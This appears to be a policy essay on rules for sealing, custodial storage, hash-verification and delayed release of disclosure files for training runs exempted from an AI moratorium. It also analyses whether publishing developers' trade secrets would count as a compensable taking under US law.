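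4. The authority stores the file, and so does at least one custodian that it does not control.
5. If the developer changes the run, it deposits a new dated entry and the authority publishes that entry's digest straight away. Each entry contains the digest of the previous one, which fixes their order.
6. When the authority releases a part, anyone can calculate its digest on an ordinary computer and compare it with the published one.

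The random characters prevent guessing. Without them, if one part contained only the planned FLOP, a rival could calculate the digests of many plausible figures until one matched. Each part needs its own digest because the parts come out at different times, and because blacking out a single word changes the digest of the whole part. Readers could then check the engineering details in month 12 while the algorithmic insights stayed sealed.

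A forger trying to replace a file that somebody else had written would need about 2²⁵⁶ brute-force attempts to find another with the same SHA-256 digest. A developer that prepared two versions in advance, one to deposit and one to substitute later, would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find a matching pair. Both are far beyond any computer, but a flaw in the function could provide a shortcut. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same digest under SHA-1, an older function. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which algorithms are affected by the weaknesses they announced in December 2026, so publishing a second digest from a function with a different design, such as SHA-3, would be sensible.

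Matching digests prove that the file is unaltered, but not that its contents are true. If the developer deposited a false description of its data in month 0, the digests would still match in month 12. But the deposit would preserve the false description, so the developer couldn't later replace its application with a more accurate one and claim to have disclosed everything.

To test whether the file is true, inspectors would have to compare it with the run. They could visit without notice during training, calculate the digests of the code and data on the cluster, and check them against the deposited ones. A mismatch with no dated entry to explain it would mean that the developer had either lied at the start or changed the run without reporting it. The inspectors would also have to make sure that the cluster was not using data they had not been shown.

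### Rules for releasing the file

Release should be automatic. Requiring officials to approve a document before anyone can read it can delay disclosure, as American declassification shows. For the medical run, a custodian would publish the 12-month part on the due date unless it received a written order to wait. The authority would have to prepare the public version before the grant, since a custodian can't be expected to remove patients' names at the last minute.

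Some extensions would be reasonable. A developer might discover in month 10 that its engineering details reveal a security weakness at a site it still uses. To get an extension, it should have to identify the passages affected, explain what has changed since the grant and apply at least two months before the due date. The rest of the file would be released on time.

A small panel with a judge and independent technical experts would be better suited to decide the developer's request. The developer shouldn't decide it, and neither should the Director-General, who authorized the exemption and might be embarrassed by the file. The panel should publish its reasons in general terms, so outsiders can see whether it is protecting a hospital or an official's reputation.

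If the panel misses its own deadline, it would be better to postpone release once, for 30 days, and then publish the file even if the panel still hasn't decided. For the medical run, the panel would have until month 13. If the file stayed sealed until the panel decided, as happens with American chemical regulators, an official could keep the file sealed by ignoring the request.

Extensions should also have a firm limit. Suppose a developer could ask for another six months as often as it liked and the panel agreed 80% of the time. The average file would come out 36 months after the grant instead of 12, and about 13% of files would still be sealed after five years. If the developer could get at most two extensions of three months each, everything in the 12-month part would be public by month 18.

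This limit can't apply to the parts whose release depends on a condition, such as algorithmic insights or an unfixed danger. For those, the panel should check every six months whether the condition has been met and publish the answer. Otherwise they could easily stay secret permanently.

Early release is useful when the public gains a stronger reason to see the file. If reviewers found in month 5 that the medical run's data was mostly computer code, there would be little reason to protect the developer's commercial plans until month 12. The panel could give the developer two weeks to respond, then publish that part of the file before the model is released in month 7. The risk of early disclosure would give developers another reason not to lie.

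A rival might make a false accusation of abuse to see the file, so early release for abuse should require a finding by the panel. The release should not automatically include algorithmic insights or security details, because an abuse does not make them less useful to a covert project.

Serious incidents need a slightly different rule, because developers would have a strong reason to hide accidents if any accident unsealed the whole file. The rule could unseal only the passages that help explain an incident if the developer reports it promptly, and the entire 12-month part if the developer conceals it.

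### How the release could still fail

Heavy redaction can make a file nearly useless even if it is released on time. To prevent this, the treaty could list facts that nobody may redact, including the developer's purpose, the broad types of data and the reasons for granting the exemption. Reviewers who have read the full version should be free to say whether the missing passages matter. The authority could also publish the share of each file it withheld, so that unusually heavy redaction would stand out.

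A single government could also block the release if the treaty gave it a veto. The draft lets any member of the Executive Council veto an exemption, which makes abuse harder. A veto over publication would make abuse easier, because a government could use it to hide a favour to one of its own companies.

Even without a formal veto, a government could pressure a custodian on its territory. Giving complete copies to seven custodians in different countries would make this harder, but any one of them could leak the file. Instead, the 12-month part could be encrypted and the key split into seven shares, so that opening it requires any four. If each custodian independently had a 10% chance of failing to act on the due date, release would fail about 0.3% of the time, compared with 52% if all seven shares were needed.

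But the custodians might not be independent. If the United States, China and the Coalition Technical Body each held a share and refused to use it, the other four would all have to act, and they would succeed only about two times in three. Most of the shares should therefore go to institutions that had no part in granting the exemption.

The developer might not exist by month 12, especially if it set up a separate company just for the medical run. The custodians should already have the file, so its release wouldn't depend on the company's survival. A buyer of the business could ask for any remaining extensions but should not get a new 12-month period. The authority should also hold a sealed copy of the finished model from the end of training, because a bankrupt company might delete its own copy or sell it abroad.

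## Can a company's trade secrets lawfully be published when the delay ends?

Even if every custodian is ready to act on the due date, the developer could ask a court to stop the release or to make the government pay compensation. US law on such claims is the most developed, and the outcome there depends heavily on what the government promised when the developer handed over its information.

### What counts as a trade secret

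Under both federal and California law, a trade secret is information that is valuable to a company because its competitors don't know it, and that the company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, points out that this could cover much of what an AI company knows, including its training data, how it uses computing power and what it has found doesn't work. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a certain capability might qualify. The developer of the medical run could therefore object to both the notice in month 0 and the detailed file in month 12, although courts are less likely to protect a general description than a set of instructions.

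Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its legal protection when published, and anyone may then use what they read in the public file. Telling the secret to someone who has no duty to keep it confidential also ends the protection, so interim reviewers would have to accept a duty of confidentiality before opening the file.

Information can also lose trade secret protection without any official release, because information that is generally known in an industry is not a trade secret. If rivals had worked out half of the medical run's engineering details by month 12, the developer could claim only for the other half.

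### Monsanto's three sets of data

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case on whether publishing a secret counts as a taking is the US Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the EPA before selling them, and it had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. Congress changed the rules on disclosing such data twice, and the Court ruled separately on each period.

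Before 22 October 1972, pesticide law did not say whether the government could publish the data. The general Trade Secrets Act made it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without legal authority, but the Court did not regard this as a promise of confidentiality. It reasoned that pesticides had long worried the public, so Monsanto should have foreseen that the government might decide to publish. The Court therefore held that publishing data submitted in that period would not be a taking. Justice O'Connor dissented on this point.

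From that date until 30 September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets when they submitted them, and the law barred EPA from publishing anything the agency agreed was a trade secret. The Court held that this explicit guarantee gave Monsanto a "reasonable investment-backed expectation", roughly a well-founded belief that a company relied on when it invested. Publishing these data without adequately compensating Monsanto would be a taking.

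From 1 October 1978, the law allowed EPA to disclose most health and safety data at any time. Monsanto knew this and submitted data anyway to get its registrations, so it could not complain when EPA disclosed the data.

The Court held that the lower court had been wrong to block part of the law. Hattingh is mistaken in writing that the Court struck that part down. Monsanto's remedy was to claim money from the government. So a government that broke its promise to the medical developer would probably have to pay compensation, and the public would still get the file.

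The 1978 law also separated access to the data from their use. For ten years, EPA could not rely on one company's data about a new active ingredient to approve a competitor's product without the first company's permission. An authority over exempted runs could similarly publish the medical file in month 12 but refuse, for a further period, to exempt a rival's copy of the run unless the rival paid the original developer. That would preserve some of the file's commercial value, though it wouldn't hinder a covert project.

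### Setting the date before the developer applies

If the developer knows the release date before applying for the exemption, the medical run would be in the same position as Monsanto's data from after 1978. Shortening the delay after the exemption is granted would make the run's position more like that of the data from the middle period. The table applies this reasoning to a promised 12-month delay.

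| What happens | Likely claim for compensation |
|---|---|
| The file comes out in month 12 | Weak, because the developer accepted the date |
| A new law in month 3 moves publication to month 6 | Strong for any real trade secrets in the file |
| A panel finds an abuse and releases the file in month 6, using a power in the original terms | Weak, because the developer accepted that risk |
| The same panel acts without such a power | Strong for real trade secrets, unless the abuse itself forfeits the promise |
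| The authority postpones publication to month 18 | None, because the developer keeps its secrets for longer |

If a new law moved publication from month 12 to month 6, the developer would presumably lose only the value of six more months of secrecy, since the secrets were due to become public in month 12 anyway. That loss might still be large, because those six months include the product's launch. Legislators who want shorter delays could avoid the problem by applying them only to later exemptions, or by writing the reductions into the original law.

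The release date should be set in a statute, or in a regulation that a statute authorizes, because the Trade Secrets Act applies to an agency's formal decisions as well as to leaks by its staff. The application form shouldn't contain a general assurance that the authority will protect commercial secrets, because a developer could later cite it to challenge the release date.

### When no one had promised secrecy

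*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the main reason to doubt that a clear rule is always enough. A Massachusetts law would have let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if this could reduce risks to public health. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the law even though nobody had explicitly promised the companies secrecy. According to Hattingh, the court found that the companies could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret.

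The medical run differs from the tobacco case because no developer has a history of receiving exemptions from an AI moratorium, whereas tobacco companies were already selling their products when Massachusetts asked for the recipes. The developer would also create most of the secrets in the file after reading the rules.

Some trade secrets would be older, however. Suppose the developer uses a training method that it invented in 2025, when no law provided for its publication. It could argue, much as Philip Morris did, that it had invested in the method expecting to keep it secret. The authority could ask applicants to list such methods before the grant, and let them either leave a method out of the run or accept its eventual publication. The problem is smaller for algorithmic insights, which have no fixed release date under the proposed schedule.

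Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has been much less sympathetic to companies. It covers California, where many AI developers are based. The court upheld an Oregon law on drug prices by two votes to one, according to PYMNTS. The law lets the state publish drugmakers' trade secrets if this is in the public interest. The industry association PhRMA (2026) complains that the court's reasoning prevents drugmakers from ever bringing a takings claim over their secrets, because their industry is highly regulated. AI training under a moratorium would surely be highly regulated too.

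But designing a disclosure rule around that decision would be risky. PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to overturn it, and in June 2026 the Court invited the federal government to give its views (Scherer, 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*). Elon Musk's AI company xAI supports PhRMA, arguing in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit's approach conflicts with *Monsanto* and would expose anything from xAI's training data to Coca-Cola's formula.

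### Has the developer really consented?

A company that cannot legally train its model without an exemption has little choice about the terms. Monsanto made nearly the same objection, since it could not sell a pesticide without registering it. The US Supreme Court replied that the government was entitled to restrict pesticides. It held that a company that knowingly gave up its data in exchange for a registration had not suffered a taking, as long as the condition was rationally related to a legitimate government interest. The Court also noted that Monsanto kept expanding its research and submitting data after the 1978 changes.

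This is a weak form of consent, and the Court has since limited it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. The Court ruled for the growers and refused to treat ordinary trade in raisins as a special benefit granted in exchange for their property. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous products and information on their dangers.

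A training run that governments have banned as a threat to humanity seems more like a pesticide than a raisin. The comparison would be less convincing for a run that needed an exemption because of its size but that most experts considered harmless, particularly if companies had been doing similar runs freely for years. The condition should also be limited to information that helps people check the exemption, so a demand for the medical developer's customer list would be hard to defend.

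### Where xAI's case stands

The closest test for AI so far is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as the data's sources and types and whether it includes personal information. The law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law takes its property, forces it to speak and is too vague.

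On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge found xAI's complaint too abstract. xAI conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets and did not claim that its own were unique. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that the judge accepted that dataset details could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. xAI might therefore do better with specific evidence.

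The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The appeal is only about temporary relief. The lower court has paused the rest of the case, so a final ruling on the takings claim could take a long time.

AB 2013 has no delay, and its summaries are much closer to the "broad types of training data" in the month-0 notice than to a detailed file. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries, which suggests that developers can write them without revealing much. A victory for California would therefore support the legality of the notice, but it would provide little support for publishing engineering details in month 12.

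The free-speech claim may be a bigger threat than the trade-secret claim. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad free-speech ruling could endanger almost any disclosure law, while a ruling on trade secrets would probably do less damage. Announcing a release date in advance doesn't answer the free-speech objection. It might help if the developer reported only to the authority and the authority published the information, because the Ninth Circuit generally applies its strictest test to laws that make a company speak directly to the public, unless the speech is commercial.

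### The argument for settling expectations early

Hattingh argues that governments should decide now which AI secrets may become public, before companies start to rely on the lack of a rule. He particularly criticizes transparency bills that let developers redact any trade secret they like. Companies could come to expect permanent secrecy under such a bill, and that expectation could strengthen their claims against stricter rules later. Hattingh would deny protection to secrets that the public needs in order to understand catastrophic risks, and would let the state challenge redactions.

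The argument is persuasive for information that doesn't exist yet. It is weaker for older information, as Hattingh acknowledges in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026). AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, and a company can't retroactively stay out of the California market for that year. It may also be getting late to set expectations of disclosure, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, both explicitly exempt trade secrets.

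Besides a company's expectations, courts in these cases usually weigh the economic damage to the company and the character of the government's action, including its public purpose. Hattingh concedes that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's interest in xAI's data. The medical developer could make the same argument about its file, which interim reviewers would already have read. The authority would then have to show what outsiders could add, for example by pointing to judgements on which the reviewers had disagreed.

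A public-interest exception also gives companies less warning than a fixed date. A developer can plan around "12 months after the grant", but it can't know in advance which pages an official will consider necessary for the public.

### Government runs and classified files

The Takings Clause protects private owners, so a federal laboratory that trained its own model would have no claim against the federal government. A contractor that supplied data or methods for the run might have one.

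For a government run, the main obstacle would be classification. AB 2013 doesn't cover models made solely for national security and available only to federal bodies. If a moratorium's disclosure rule had the same exception, a government could hide a doubtful run from the public by labeling it military. Some passages might have to stay secret longer, but a government should get an exemption from the moratorium only if it is willing to state the run's broad purpose and size in an unclassified notice.

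### What a treaty would have to say

A treaty can't remove the constitutional right to compensation in the United States, and many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law implementing them. The treaty should therefore require each country to pass such a law before any developer on its territory receives an exemption. The law would authorize publication on the due date, make publication a condition of every exemption, and specify who pays compensation if a court rules that publication is a taking of property. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to protect trade secrets, so the new treaty should specify whether that obligation or the duty to publish prevails.

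Each government would also need to consent in advance to publication by custodians in other countries. Otherwise it could order its own custodian not to publish and treat a release from abroad as a leak of state secrets. The duty to publish, like the penalties for earlier conduct, should still apply after a government withdraws from the treaty.

No court could easily force a great power to release a file it wanted to hide. The treaty could at least penalize refusal by barring new exemptions for every developer in that country until the overdue file was public. This rule should apply automatically, because the government withholding the file could veto any penalty that needed the Executive Council's approval.
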